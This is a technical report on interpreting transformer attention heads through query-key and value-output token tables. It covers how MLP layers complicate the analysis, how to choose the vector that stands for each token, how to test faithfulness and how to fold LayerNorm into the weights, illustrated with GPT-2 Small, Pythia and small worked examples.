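# Token-to-Token Analysis of Attention Heads in Transformers with MLP Layers

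## How attention heads, MLP layers and token tables fit together

An attention head is part of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It carries information from earlier places in a text to later ones. A head consists of a few fixed matrices, so an analyst can describe it without running the model, by multiplying those matrices with the ones that turn tokens (words or pieces of words) into vectors and vectors back into tokens. This produces two tables over the model's vocabulary. The first shows how strongly the head attends from any token to any other. The second shows, for each token the head might attend to, which next tokens become more or less likely as a result.

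Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic worked out these tables in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) for small transformers whose only layers were attention layers. Transformers in ordinary use also contain MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters. The tables are not exact for models with MLP layers, and their usefulness depends on the analyst's choices and on tests against the running model.

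### From text to next-token scores

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. A column vector t represents each token. It is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's slot and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix W_E has one column per token, so the product W_E t is that token's column. In GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 and a standard test subject in this field, that column has 768 numbers.

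The residual stream is a running vector at each position. It starts as the embedding, and every attention head and MLP layer adds its output to it. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream at any depth as the initial embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. Token tables are possible because each term in this sum can be followed separately.

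A standard transformer block has an attention layer, made of several heads that run in parallel, followed by an MLP layer. GPT-2 Small has twelve blocks with twelve heads each. An attention head reads from other positions in the text, while an MLP layer works on one position at a time. The MLP layer multiplies the residual vector by a matrix W_in to get the inputs of a few thousand neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each input, and multiplies the results by a second matrix W_out to get a vector as wide as the residual stream.

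After the last block, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Adding 1 to a token's logit therefore multiplies its odds against any unchanged token by e, about 2.7. Since W_U is linear, the logits also split into a sum with one term per component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains this decomposition in detail.

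### Inside one head

An attention head performs two separable operations. It sets how much weight each earlier position gets, and it computes what to add to the residual stream given those weights.

For the first, let q be the residual vector at the position doing the reading and k the residual vector at a position it might read from. The head projects both down to a small number of dimensions, d_head, using matrices W_Q and W_K, and takes the dot product:

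`score = (W_Q q)^T (W_K k) / sqrt(d_head) = q^T W_QK k / sqrt(d_head)`

The head's query-key matrix is W_QK = W_Q^T W_K. In this report, q and k always mean the full residual vectors, though many texts use them for the projected vectors. The head computes a score for the current position and every earlier one, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j.

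For the second operation, the head multiplies each residual vector x_j by W_V, which projects it down to d_head dimensions, and then by W_O, which projects it back up. The two always act together, so a single matrix W_OV = W_O W_V can replace them. At position i, the head adds the weighted sum of W_OV x_j over all positions j that it can attend to.

| Symbol | Shape in GPT-2 Small | Role |
|---|---|---|
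| W_E | 768 × 50,257 | Turns a token into a vector |
| W_U | 50,257 × 768 | Turns the final vector into logits |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | 64 × 768 | Project the stream into the head |
| W_O | 768 × 64 | Projects the head's result back into the stream |
| W_QK = W_Q^T W_K | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | Sets where the head attends |
| W_OV = W_O W_V | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | Sets what the head writes |

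Notation varies between papers. Elhage and colleagues use column vectors, as this report does, but leave out the factor sqrt(d_head). Ferrando and colleagues use row vectors, which reverses the order of every product, and Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes W_QK as W_Q W_K^T. Because W_QK is square, mixing conventions causes no error message, and the resulting table has the right shape but with queries and keys swapped.

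### The exact case: one layer and no MLP

Take a transformer with a single attention layer between the embedding and the unembedding. The stream at position i begins as W_E t_i, each head h adds its weighted sum, and W_U multiplies the total:

`logits_i = W_U ( W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_OV^h W_E t_j )`

Multiplying out the bracket gives

`logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij ( W_U W_OV^h W_E ) t_j`

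Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per route through the model, and every route begins and ends at tokens.

The first term, W_U W_E, bypasses the attention heads. It depends only on the current token, so it can express at most a bigram table, which records which tokens tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues found that it often held pairs that general grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

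In the second term, each head contributes through its **value-output table**, W_U W_OV W_E, a matrix with one row and one column per vocabulary token. The column for token a lists the change in every output logit when the head puts all its attention on a. If the head puts only 30 percent of its attention on a, each change is 30 percent as large.

The attention weights are computed from the scores, which in this model can also be written in terms of tokens. Substituting W_E t for q and k in the score formula gives the **query-key table**, W_E^T W_QK W_E, with every entry divided by sqrt(d_head). The row for token b lists the scores for every token that b might attend to when b is the current token.

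A head's query-key and value-output tables can be read separately, even though the head uses both at once. Elhage and colleagues justify this with a thought experiment. Suppose we run the model once, record every attention weight, and then run it again with the attention weights fixed at those values. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, given by the value-output tables and the bigram table together. Only the query-key tables influence the attention weights recorded in the first run.

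Each head has two tables, and with a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Their rank is low, however, because all of a head's computation passes through d_head dimensions. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025), which studies how many facts an attention layer can store, bounds the rank of each table by this dimension. An analyst can therefore store a table as a product of thin matrices and compute only the rows and columns of interest. The same two products are still used for attention-only models. For example, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) bases a spectral analysis of the heads on them.

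### One skip-trigram through both tables

The query-key and value-output tables share an index, the attended token. Joining them on that index gives a pattern over three tokens, A ... B C, where A occurs somewhere earlier, B is the current token, and C is a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram. The query-key entry for (B, A) gives how strongly B attends to A, and the value-output entry for (C, A) gives how that attention affects the logit of C.

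As an example with invented numbers, suppose the text so far is "keep it in". In one head's query-key table, the row for "in" has scores of 4 for "keep", 1 for "it" and 0 for "in" itself. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. In the head's value-output table, the column for "keep" has +3 for "mind" and +2.5 for "bay". Attention to "keep" therefore adds 0.94 × 3, or about 2.8, to the logit of "mind". This multiplies the odds of "mind" roughly seventeenfold, so the head has implemented the pattern "keep ... in mind".

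It has also added about 2.3 to the logit of "bay", although nobody writes "keep it in bay". The entry for "bay" helps predict "keep ... at bay", but the value-output table does not depend on whether the current token is "in" or "at". Elhage and colleagues found such errors often in trained models and described them as bugs. They occur because a head is factored into two tables, one relating A to B and the other relating A to C, so no single head can store a fact about all three at once. Another part of the model, such as the bigram table's entry for "in" followed by "bay", may cancel the error, so an entry in a head's table does not establish that the model makes the corresponding mistake.

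A second limit comes from softmax, which makes the attention weights sum to 1. If the text contained one more earlier token, and "in" gave it a score of 6, the weight on "keep" would drop from 0.94 to 0.12. The boost to "mind" would fall from 2.8 to under 0.4, even though the table entries for "keep", "in" and "mind" had not changed. The two tables and the softmax together still reproduce the head exactly, but a list of skip-trigrams that treats each one as independent does not. To know what a head does in practice, an analyst also has to know which tokens tend to occur together.

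With those cautions, the entries in real models are often easy to understand. Many come from quirks of tokenization. The name "Ralph" is usually one token when a space precedes it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", when none does. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and then raise the probability of "alph". Most heads in their one-layer models did some form of copying, meaning that attending to a token raised the probability of that token or a closely related one. By a summary statistic based on the eigenvalues of the value-output table, ten of the twelve heads in one model were copying heads.

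The derivation leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters a component; biases, which are constant terms; and position, which lets a head attend more to nearby tokens whatever they are.

### What an MLP layer before the head changes

In a deeper model, most heads read a stream to which MLP layers have already added their outputs. This complicates the analysis, but the nonlinear function inside the MLP is not a problem by itself, even though path expansion works only on linear maps.

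To see this, consider an MLP layer m whose input is the embedding of the current token and nothing more. However complicated m may be, it returns one fixed vector for each vocabulary token. An analyst can run it 50,000 times, once per token, and write down every answer. Put

`e(t) = W_E t + m(W_E t)`

and collect these vectors as the columns of a matrix E. If a later head reads exactly e(t) at each position, its query-key table is E^T W_QK E (again divided by sqrt(d_head)) and its value-output table, with no further layers after the head, is W_U W_OV E. These are the old formulas with E in place of W_E, and they are just as exact. The columns of E are often called effective embeddings, and they are one of several possible choices of token vector, the vector that stands for a vocabulary token at a head's input.

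Some real models come close to this. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, notes that the GPT-NeoX family, which includes the widely studied Pythia models, computes the attention and MLP layers of a block in parallel from the same input. The first MLP layer, MLP0, therefore receives the embedding before any attention output is added to it, so its output for a given token is the same in every text.

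GPT-2 and most other models use the sequential arrangement, in which the MLP layer reads the stream after attention has written to it. Let a_i be the sum of what the heads of the first block add at position i. A head in the second block then reads

`r_i = W_E t_i + a_i + m(W_E t_i + a_i)`

The vector a_i depends on the earlier tokens. Because m is nonlinear, its output does not split into a part for the current token and a part for the context, so path expansion cannot continue as before. A ReLU neuron, for example, returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. If the token "bank" contributes −1 to the neuron's input and attention to an earlier "river" contributes +2, the neuron returns 1. Fed separately, the two contributions would return 0 and 2. The amount that "river" adds to the output also depends on the current token. It raises the output from 0 to 1 at "bank", but would raise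 it from 1 to 3 at a token that contributes +1.

Context and the nonlinearity together make an exact token table impractical. With only context, there would be a sum of terms, each with its own token table, and with only the nonlinearity, a single list would be enough. With both, an exact list needs an entry for every context, and there are 2.5 billion contexts of just two tokens.

Elhage and colleagues show that in a one-layer model, the input to each neuron, just before the nonlinear function, is still a sum over tokens. W_in W_E gives the contribution of the current token, and W_in W_OV W_E gives the contribution of a token that a particular head attends to. An analyst can therefore tell which tokens drive a neuron up or down. The neuron's output is the first quantity that can't be broken down this way.

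How much this matters for a given head has to be measured. A head in GPT-2 Small reads its keys through 64 dimensions out of 768, so context may change the other 704 a lot without altering any attention score. Using the plain embedding W_E for heads beyond the first block is risky, however. In a model that Oskin trained with the GPT-2 Small architecture, the bottom two layers erased the input token from its original direction in the stream and stored it elsewhere. Later heads in such a model can still access the token's identity, but a table built from W_E relies on the original direction, which no longer holds it.

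### The analyst's task in order

To analyze a head with MLP layers on both sides, the analyst first chooses one vector for each vocabulary token. Each vector should resemble the head's input when that token occurs in real text. The choice may differ between the query side and the key side, and the rest of the analysis depends on it.

Then come **the remaining terms of the score**. Write the true residual vector at the query position as e_q + c_q, the chosen token vector plus whatever the context has added, and likewise e_k + c_k at the key position. The score expands into four terms:

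`e_q^T W_QK e_k + e_q^T W_QK c_k + c_q^T W_QK e_k + c_q^T W_QK c_k`

all divided by sqrt(d_head). Only the first is in the query-key table. The analyst has to show that the other three are small, or that they shift all the competing scores by about the same amount and so cancel in the softmax, or else has to include them in the analysis. Normalisation, biases and position enter at this stage as well.

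The third step is **to compute both tables**. The value-output table is also limited by what happens after the head, because the product W_U W_OV e covers only the direct path from the head's output to the unembedding. Every later layer also receives that output and may strengthen, reverse or reuse it.

Reading a head's output this way is similar to using the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate residual vector to see which tokens it already predicts. It therefore has the same weaknesses. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the logit lens shows what information is present at a layer, which may be neither what the model eventually outputs nor what it uses internally. In early layers, the lens may not reliably show even that. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the lens's top-ranked tokens in early layers came mostly from outside the thousand most frequent,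 and attributed this to the lens failing to decode those layers. A value-output table for a head in the early layers of a deep model may be unreliable for the same reason.

Last, the analyst has **to test the tables** against the running model. A table is faithful if it matches what the head computes on real text. The simplest check compares the table's scores with the head's actual scores. A stronger check intervenes on the model, usually by mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a dataset. Analysts can instead set the output to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, not necessarily a neutral one.

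Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the formula for scoring such a test. It applies to a circuit, a subset of the model's components that supposedly explains some behaviour. They mean-ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how well the behaviour survives, for instance by how much the model prefers "are" to "is" after a plural subject:

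`faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)`

If the preference is 5 logits in the full model, 1 with everything ablated and 4 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.75. A related measure, completeness, is based on how much of the behaviour remains when the circuit is ablated instead. If the circuit is perfect, none remains.

A high score on this test is weaker evidence than it looks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation but reports that its circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter method that swaps in activations from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average, which removes the cases where variation in that output would have disrupted the result. This is a serious concern for token tables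 because they leave out the part of the head's input that varies with context.

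## Choosing the vector that represents each token

A head's input for a given token varies between occurrences, so any single vector chosen to represent the token leaves something out. A poor choice is hard to notice because W_QK and W_OV produce a full table of numbers from any set of vectors. The candidate vectors differ mainly in how much of the model before the head they include.

### The raw embedding

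The token's column of W_E is the right vector for heads in block 0. These heads read the residual stream before any MLP layer has written to it, when the stream contains only the token's embedding and, in GPT-2, a vector for the token's position. The forum post *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2* builds its query-key table from these embeddings and handles position in separate terms.

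For a head in any block after the first, the raw embedding omits everything that earlier layers have added. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) inferred what heads do from their value-output tables in six models, ranging in size from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1 70B. They used raw embeddings for heads in the first layer and, in five of the models, passed the embeddings through MLP0 for heads in all later layers. In Llama-3.1 70B they got better results without MLP0, so it is worth checking in each model whether MLP0 helps.

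The raw embeddings of different tokens can also share a large component. In the discussion under *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a commenter reported that the embeddings of GPT-Neo, an open model about as large as GPT-2 Small, have an average length of 11.4, while their mean has a length of 11. Subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine similarity between two tokens from 0.93 to 0.0024. A shared component on the key side adds the same amount to every score in a row, which cancels in the softmax, but one on the query side changes each key's score by an amount that depends only on the key, which does not cancel.

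### MLP0's output, with or without the embedding

Let e be a token's raw embedding, and let m be the output of MLP0 (including the normalisation before it) when its input is e alone. Analysts use either m or e + m as the token vector, and call both effective embeddings. The sum is what the residual stream would contain after block 0 if that block's attention heads added nothing. Using m alone also leaves out e, although e is still in the stream when later heads read it.

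Papers often write "MLP0(W_E)" without making clear whether they mean MLP0's output alone. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong et al., 2023), which studies heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", used the output alone. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) appears to have done the same, based on its description of the key input to the head it studied in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small.

Others add the embedding back to MLP0's output. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) uses x + MLP0(LayerNorm(x)), where x is the embedding, and reports better results than with x alone. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) is a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team on how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The second post defines the effective embedding of a surname as the embedding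 plus MLP0's output.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran prompts through GPT-2 Small and took the residual stream after the first MLP layer (MLP0). These vectors contain the embedding, MLP0's output and whatever the first block's attention heads added in that prompt. Anyone reproducing a published table should check the code as well as the formula.

"With attention removed" can also mean several things. The simplest method sets the attention output of block 0 to zero. However, the average output of those heads may not be zero, and MLP0 learned its weights with that average as part of its input. An analyst can instead use the average attention output, or let each token attend only to itself. Because MLP0 is nonlinear, each method gives a somewhat different m.

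### What each choice discards from the score

Suppose the query token has embedding e and MLP0 output m, and the key token has e' and m'. Ignoring the division by sqrt(d_head), the score between their sums is

`(e + m)^T W_QK (e' + m') = e^T W_QK e' + e^T W_QK m' + m^T W_QK e' + m^T W_QK m'`

A table built from e + m, the sum of the embedding and MLP0's output, keeps all four terms. A table built from raw embeddings keeps only e^T W_QK e', and one built from MLP0's output alone keeps only m^T W_QK m'. Both omit the two mixed terms, which pair the embedding on one side with MLP0's output on the other.

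An analyst can compute the four tables separately for the head being studied to see which have large entries. This is better than adopting another paper's convention, and it takes little compute because each table has rank at most d_head. For example, if only m^T W_QK m' has large entries, the choice between m and e + m hardly affects that head's attention.

The value-output table has no mixed terms, because W_U W_OV (e + m) is the sum of W_U W_OV e and W_U W_OV m. Leaving out the embedding therefore removes only one term, which the analyst can inspect as a separate table. Leaving it out of the query-key table is riskier because that removes three of the four terms.

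The real vectors also contain context, c at the query position and c' at the key position. Multiplying out (e + m + c) and (e' + m' + c') gives nine terms, and the four above are the ones that don't involve c or c'.

### A three-token example

Take a model whose residual stream has three dimensions and whose vocabulary is A, B and C, with these embeddings:

`A = (1, 0, 0)    B = (0, 1, 0)    C = (1, 1, 0)`

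MLP0 has a single neuron, which computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and writes the result into the third dimension. The neuron is an AND gate that activates only when the first two components are both present. The third post in Google DeepMind's series gives the same formula for a neuron that would detect "Michael" and "Jordan" together.

The neuron returns 0 for A and B and 1 for C, so MLP0's output is (0, 0, 0) for A and B and (0, 0, 1) for C. The sums e + m are (1, 0, 0) for A, (0, 1, 0) for B and (1, 1, 1) for C.

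A head in the next block has the score 4 × q1 × k3, the first component of the query times the third component of the key, times 4. With raw embeddings, k3 is 0 for every token, so the whole table is zero. With MLP0's output alone, q1 is 0 for every token, and the table is again all zeros. The sum gives the correct table:

| | Key A | Key B | Key C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query A | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Query B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
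| Query C | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The head attends to C whenever the current token is A or C. The entire score comes from the mixed term e^T W_QK m', so an analyst who used either of the simpler vectors would conclude that the head has no preference among tokens.

### How much GPT-2 Small relies on MLP0

In GPT-2 Small, later layers seem to depend far less on the raw embedding than the head in this example does. McDougall and colleagues took 3,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data, and measured the model's average loss on the first 1,024 tokens of each. Loss is the negative log probability of the correct next token, so lower is better. When they subtracted the embedding from the stream just after MLP0 added its output, the loss went from 3.047 to 3.044. In the three-token model, the same deletion would set all of the head's scores to zero.

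After block 0, GPT-2 Small doesn't need the raw embedding, at least on average over ordinary text. The slight improvement may come from GPT-2 using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. An embedding that stays in the residual stream until the end raises the current token's logit, which makes the model more likely to predict that token again.

This result supports m as a token vector for GPT-2 Small, but it doesn't show that context is unimportant. The attention heads of block 0 ran as usual in both conditions, and MLP0 received their output. Removing the embedding left a + m(W_E t + a) in the stream, where a is the attention output of block 0 in that text. The token vector is only m(W_E t), which leaves out a in both places. Testing whether that difference matters would require removing a and keeping the embedding. The average loss also doesn't show that the embedding is irrelevant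 to each head, since a few heads may change their behaviour with little effect on the loss.

Oskin (2026) found that the bottom two layers of a model with the same architecture erase the token from its original direction. This agrees with the loss result and is also a reason to be cautious about using m alone. To erase e from the stream, a layer has to write something close to −e. If MLP0 does this, its output m contains −e, which cancels in e + m but remains in m alone. A head that still responds to the original direction would then appear in the table with its preferences reversed.

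Wang and colleagues offer separate evidence that MLP0 matters. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence about two people with the name of the one who receives something. The model still performed well when they removed any single MLP layer other than the first. But it could not do the task when they removed all the MLP layers after the first, so the later layers together contribute something that is missing from any vector computed from MLP0 alone.

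It is less clear how much the attention heads of block 0 add. The commenter under *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* described MLP0 in GPT-2 as "basically part of the embed" and judged, with medium confidence, that the model makes little use of attention in that block. But *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2* identifies heads in that block that carry information about the context. Both could be right if these heads have a small effect on most tokens and a large effect on some.

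Elhelo and Geva tested the value side in a larger model, Llama-3.1 8B. They scored every head on 19 relations, such as country to capital, by how often the head's table put the right answer among its top-ranked tokens. They then ran prompts such as "This is a document about England", made the head attend only to the last word, and scored its real output the same way. Across heads, the two scores correlated at 0.71 or higher for 16 of the 19 relations. The lowest correlations were 0.46 for product to company and 0.44 for worker to place of work. The real output came from a residual vector that all the earlier layers had written to, so the high correlations suggest that an effective embedding can replace that vector for identifying the broad operation a head performs. However, the prompts were short and nearly neutral, and the measure ignores everything below the top 25 tokens (top 3 for copying).

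### Sequential and parallel blocks

Suppose the three-token model has sequential blocks, like GPT-2, and a head in block 0 adds (0, 1, 0) to A whenever B comes before it. The input to MLP0 at A is now (1, 1, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0), so the neuron returns 1, and the stream after MLP0 is (1, 1, 1). This is also the vector for C, so no later head can distinguish an A that follows B from a C.

The table still gives A a score of 0 as a key, but the true score is 4 for any query with q1 = 1. In the text "B A", with A as the current token, the table gives both positions a score of 0, so the softmax gives each a weight of one half. The real head puts a weight of about 0.98 on A. Only the key column for A is wrong. The query row for A still has the correct scores for B and C, because the first component of A has not changed.

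If the blocks were parallel, MLP0 would receive the plain embedding (1, 0, 0) and its neuron would return 0. The block-0 head would still add (0, 1, 0), giving (1, 1, 0), but the third component would stay at 0 and the table would be correct for A.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) describes models with this arrangement, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all with parallel attention and MLP layers. The models also use rotary position embeddings, which act on queries and keys inside each head and add no position vector to the stream, so MLP0's input does not depend on position either. Google DeepMind's team points out that a second table of token embeddings could replace MLP0 in such a model without changing the model's outputs.

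A head in block 1 of a Pythia model then reads

`r_i = W_E t_i + m(W_E t_i) + a_i`

The first two terms sum to the effective embedding, with the raw embedding included. The term a_i still depends on context, but it is a weighted sum of W_OV W_E t_j over the tokens that the block-0 heads attend to. Given the attention weights, the analyst can expand it into further token tables. This is impossible in GPT-2, where a_i has also passed through the nonlinearity. In Pythia, MLP1 receives a_i among its inputs, so the same problem appears from block 2 on.

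Google DeepMind used this structure in its study of athletes. MLP1 mattered little for the task. When the team replaced its output with the average, the accuracy of a probe that read the athlete's sport from the stream after layer 6 fell from 85 to 81 percent. With MLP1's output averaged and the attention weights frozen, the stream at the last token of a two-token name became the sum of a vector for the surname, a vector for the first name and a constant. The surname's vector is its embedding plus MLP0's output. The first name's vector is its embedding as moved by the block-0 heads, plus its embedding and MLP0 output as moved by the block-1 heads. "Duncan" therefore has one vector as a surname and another as a first name. Where the earlier attention is simple enough, an analyst can use several vectors for each token, one for each role it plays.

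### The context-free residual state

An effective embedding stops after MLP0, so for a head in layer 10 it omits the nine MLP layers from MLP1 to MLP9. To include them, the analyst can run the model up to the head while preventing tokens from exchanging information. McDougall and colleagues did this by setting all attention weights to zero except those from each token to itself and to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. They called the resulting vector at the head's input the **context-free residual state**.

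We let the token attend to BOS because attention weights must sum to one. Many heads put most of their weight on BOS when nothing in the text is relevant to them, so its contribution is a normal part of the residual stream. Feeding the model a single token without BOS would give a misleading vector, since models often give the first position a residual vector with an extremely large norm. Elhelo and Geva put their test words at the end of short prompts for a similar reason.

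A simpler method that gives nearly the same result is to run a two-token prompt, BOS followed by the token, for each entry in the vocabulary. For GPT-2 Small this takes about 50,000 very short runs. The result can differ from masking attention in a long text because the token is always at the second position, and because the softmax splits all the attention between BOS and the token itself. If the analyst instead sets weights to zero after the softmax, the remaining weights sum to less than one.

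The context-free state keeps everything the earlier layers compute from the token alone, including the effects of heads that attend to the current position. It excludes contributions from other tokens. For the head that McDougall and colleagues studied, it approximated the real keys better than the effective embedding did, though some error remained.

That omission matters more when a token means little by itself. The sport that "Jordan" suggests depends on whether "Michael" comes before it, and no context-free vector for "Jordan" can include that information. However, an analyst can extend the method to short phrases. When Google DeepMind ran prompts that contained only BOS and an athlete's full name, the residual stream at the name's final token gave the athlete's sport nearly as accurately as in a full prompt.

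The same Google DeepMind team measured how quickly such combinations build up with depth. If the stream at a surname were just the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, the vectors for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same total as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The deviation from this equality was about 30 percent of the maximum after layer 2 of the team's simplified model and about 50 percent after layer 6. At that depth, a table with one vector per token omits a substantial part of what the stream contains at the end of a name, although a given head may not read that part.

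### Averaging real activations

The analyst can also run the model on a large sample of ordinary text, record the residual vector at the head's input each time a token occurs, and take the average. This average has the smallest mean squared distance from the recorded vectors of any fixed vector. It includes the typical effect of context, which the context-free state leaves out.

The average also simplifies the remaining terms of the score. If e_k is the average vector for a key token and c_k is the deviation from it at one occurrence, then c_k averages to zero over that token's occurrences, and so does the error q^T W_QK c_k for any fixed query vector q. In real text, however, the query and key come from the same passage, so their deviations c_q and c_k may be related, and the term c_q^T W_QK c_k may not average to zero.

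A table entry can be right on average but wrong for every occurrence of a token. Suppose B precedes A in a quarter of A's occurrences in the three-token model with sequential blocks. The average vector for A is then (1, 0.25, 0.25), and the table gives A a score of 1 as a key when q1 = 1. The real score is 0 in three quarters of cases and 4 in the rest. A word with two senses has the same problem, because its average vector lies between the vectors for each sense.

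Averages also make the table harder to interpret. If "Jordan" often follows "Michael" in the sample, the average vector for "Jordan" contains some of what the model computes for "Michael Jordan". A high entry in the "Jordan" column may reflect "Michael" rather than "Jordan" itself. The table depends on the sampled text as well as the weights, and rare tokens may occur too seldom for a reliable average. The average is useful for comparison with the context-free state, because similar entries from the two show that the typical context has little effect on the head.

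To test whether certain heads copy names, Wang and colleagues took 1,000 individual vectors at name positions and, without averaging them, passed each through the head's W_OV and the unembedding. They then counted how often the name was among the top five tokens. This is less convenient than using one vector per token, but it shows whether the result holds across occurrences.

### Queries in late layers

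The token vectors so far all represent the token at the position where the head reads. In the last layers, this may be the wrong token for the query. By then the residual stream at the current position contains a developing prediction of the next token, and the head's attention may depend on that prediction rather than on the current token.

In such a case, the analyst can use a predicted token's unembedding vector, its row of W_U, as the query. A residual vector that points along this row gives the token a high logit. The query-key table becomes W_U W_QK E, where E contains the token vectors for the keys, and each row corresponds to a predicted token. McDougall and colleagues used this construction for their layer 10 head in GPT-2 Small, which attends to earlier occurrences of the token that the model currently predicts.

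The unembedding vector leaves out the current token, any other predictions in the residual stream, and everything else that does not lie along its direction. McDougall and colleagues found that the omitted part also influenced attention in the head they studied. The vector suits some late heads much worse than others. They found that backup heads in the same model, which take over when other heads fail, seemed not to depend on the unembedding direction at all.

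GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the unembedding vector of "love" is also its raw embedding. A table with unembedding queries therefore has the same values as one with raw-embedding queries, and only the interpretation of its rows differs. A strong diagonal could mean that the head attends to the predicted token or that it matches similar vectors wherever they occur. McDougall and colleagues therefore built a second table with effective embeddings on both sides, and its diagonal was much weaker. Pythia has separate matrices, so the two kinds of query are different vectors.

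An earlier head's output can also serve as the query. If a head in layer 9 attends to a token with vector x, it writes W_OV x to the residual stream, where W_OV is that head's OV matrix. Each row of the table stands for a token that the earlier head attends to. McDougall and colleagues used such vectors to study how heads that copy names affect the attention of later heads. This is a good choice when there is evidence that one earlier head largely determines the query, and it doesn't assume that the head writes only along unembedding vectors.

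### Choosing by depth and side

An attention head computes the query and the key at each position from the same residual vector. W_Q and W_K project that vector onto different sets of dimensions, so using different token vectors for the query and the key amounts to a claim about what the head reads for each. McDougall and colleagues studied a layer-10 head and split the difference in its attention to two names into contributions from earlier components. The largest contributions on the query side came from two layer-9 attention heads, so the queries carried the result of earlier attention. MLP0 contributed most on the key side, where the keys carried the identity of a token.

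Heads in lower layers can be different. For example, one head in layer 3 of GPT-2 Small attends to earlier copies of the current token. This matching was much clearer in the head's table when the queries were effective embeddings than when they were unembedding vectors. That is expected if the residual stream at that depth still mainly represents the current token.

These cases suggest the following starting points:

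| Position of the head | Query vector | Key and value vector |
|---|---|---|
| Block 0 | Raw embedding | Raw embedding |
| Block 1, parallel blocks | Embedding plus MLP0's output | Embedding plus MLP0's output |
| Early blocks after block 0, sequential blocks | Embedding plus MLP0's output | Embedding plus MLP0's output |
| Middle blocks | Context-free residual state | Context-free residual state |
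| Late blocks | Unembedding of a predicted token, or an earlier head's output | Context-free residual state |

The boundaries between early, middle and late layers depend on the model. Applying the logit lens to the head's input at the query position is one way to locate the boundary between middle and late layers. An unembedding query is worth trying if the lens ranks plausible next tokens highly, but the lens gives no support for one if it mostly returns the current token or noise.

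The recommended vector in the table is the embedding plus MLP0's output, rather than MLP0's output alone, because the sum keeps the mixed terms and requires nothing extra. The loss experiment shows that MLP0's output alone is a reasonable simplification in GPT-2 Small, but it provides no evidence about other models. Keys and values come from the same position, so the same vector is the natural default for both, though W_K and W_V may use different parts of it.

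When two candidates seem reasonable, the analyst should compare them after multiplying each by W_K, W_Q or W_V, whichever applies, because only differences that remain after this step can affect the head. If any remain, building the table with each candidate shows which entries depend on the choice, and the analyst should check those entries first on real text.

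## Handling normalisation, biases and position

Once the analyst has a vector for every token, multiplying by W_QK fills in the query-key table. The head in the running model also normalises its inputs, adds biases and accounts for position. These steps can change which key has the highest score in a row, even if the token vectors are perfect.

### The full score for two tokens

In GPT-2, an operation called LayerNorm stands between the residual stream and every attention layer. Given a residual vector x with d entries, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation σ(x), multiplies each entry by a learned weight from a vector γ, and adds a learned vector β. The head then applies W_Q or W_K and adds a bias vector, b_Q or b_K. The score that position i gives to position j is

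`score_ij = (W_Q LN(x_i) + b_Q)^T (W_K LN(x_j) + b_K) / sqrt(d_head)`

Each entry in a bare query-key table is instead `e_i^T W_QK e_j / sqrt(d_head)`, where e_i and e_j are the token vectors. This leaves out all of LayerNorm, both biases, and everything in x_i and x_j other than the token vectors, including position.

### Folding LayerNorm into the weights

Most of LayerNorm can move into the weight matrices without changing the model's output. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix C = I − (1/d) 1 1^T, where 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying by the learned weights is the same as multiplying by diag(γ), a matrix with γ on its diagonal. So

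`LN(x) = diag(γ) C x / σ(x) + β`

and the projected query becomes

`W_Q LN(x) + b_Q = (W_Q diag(γ) C) x / σ(x) + (W_Q β + b_Q)`

The first bracket is the folded W_Q and the second is the folded b_Q. Keys and values work the same way. From here on, W_Q, W_K, W_QK and the biases mean the folded versions. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean and has no β, so the analyst only has to fold in γ.

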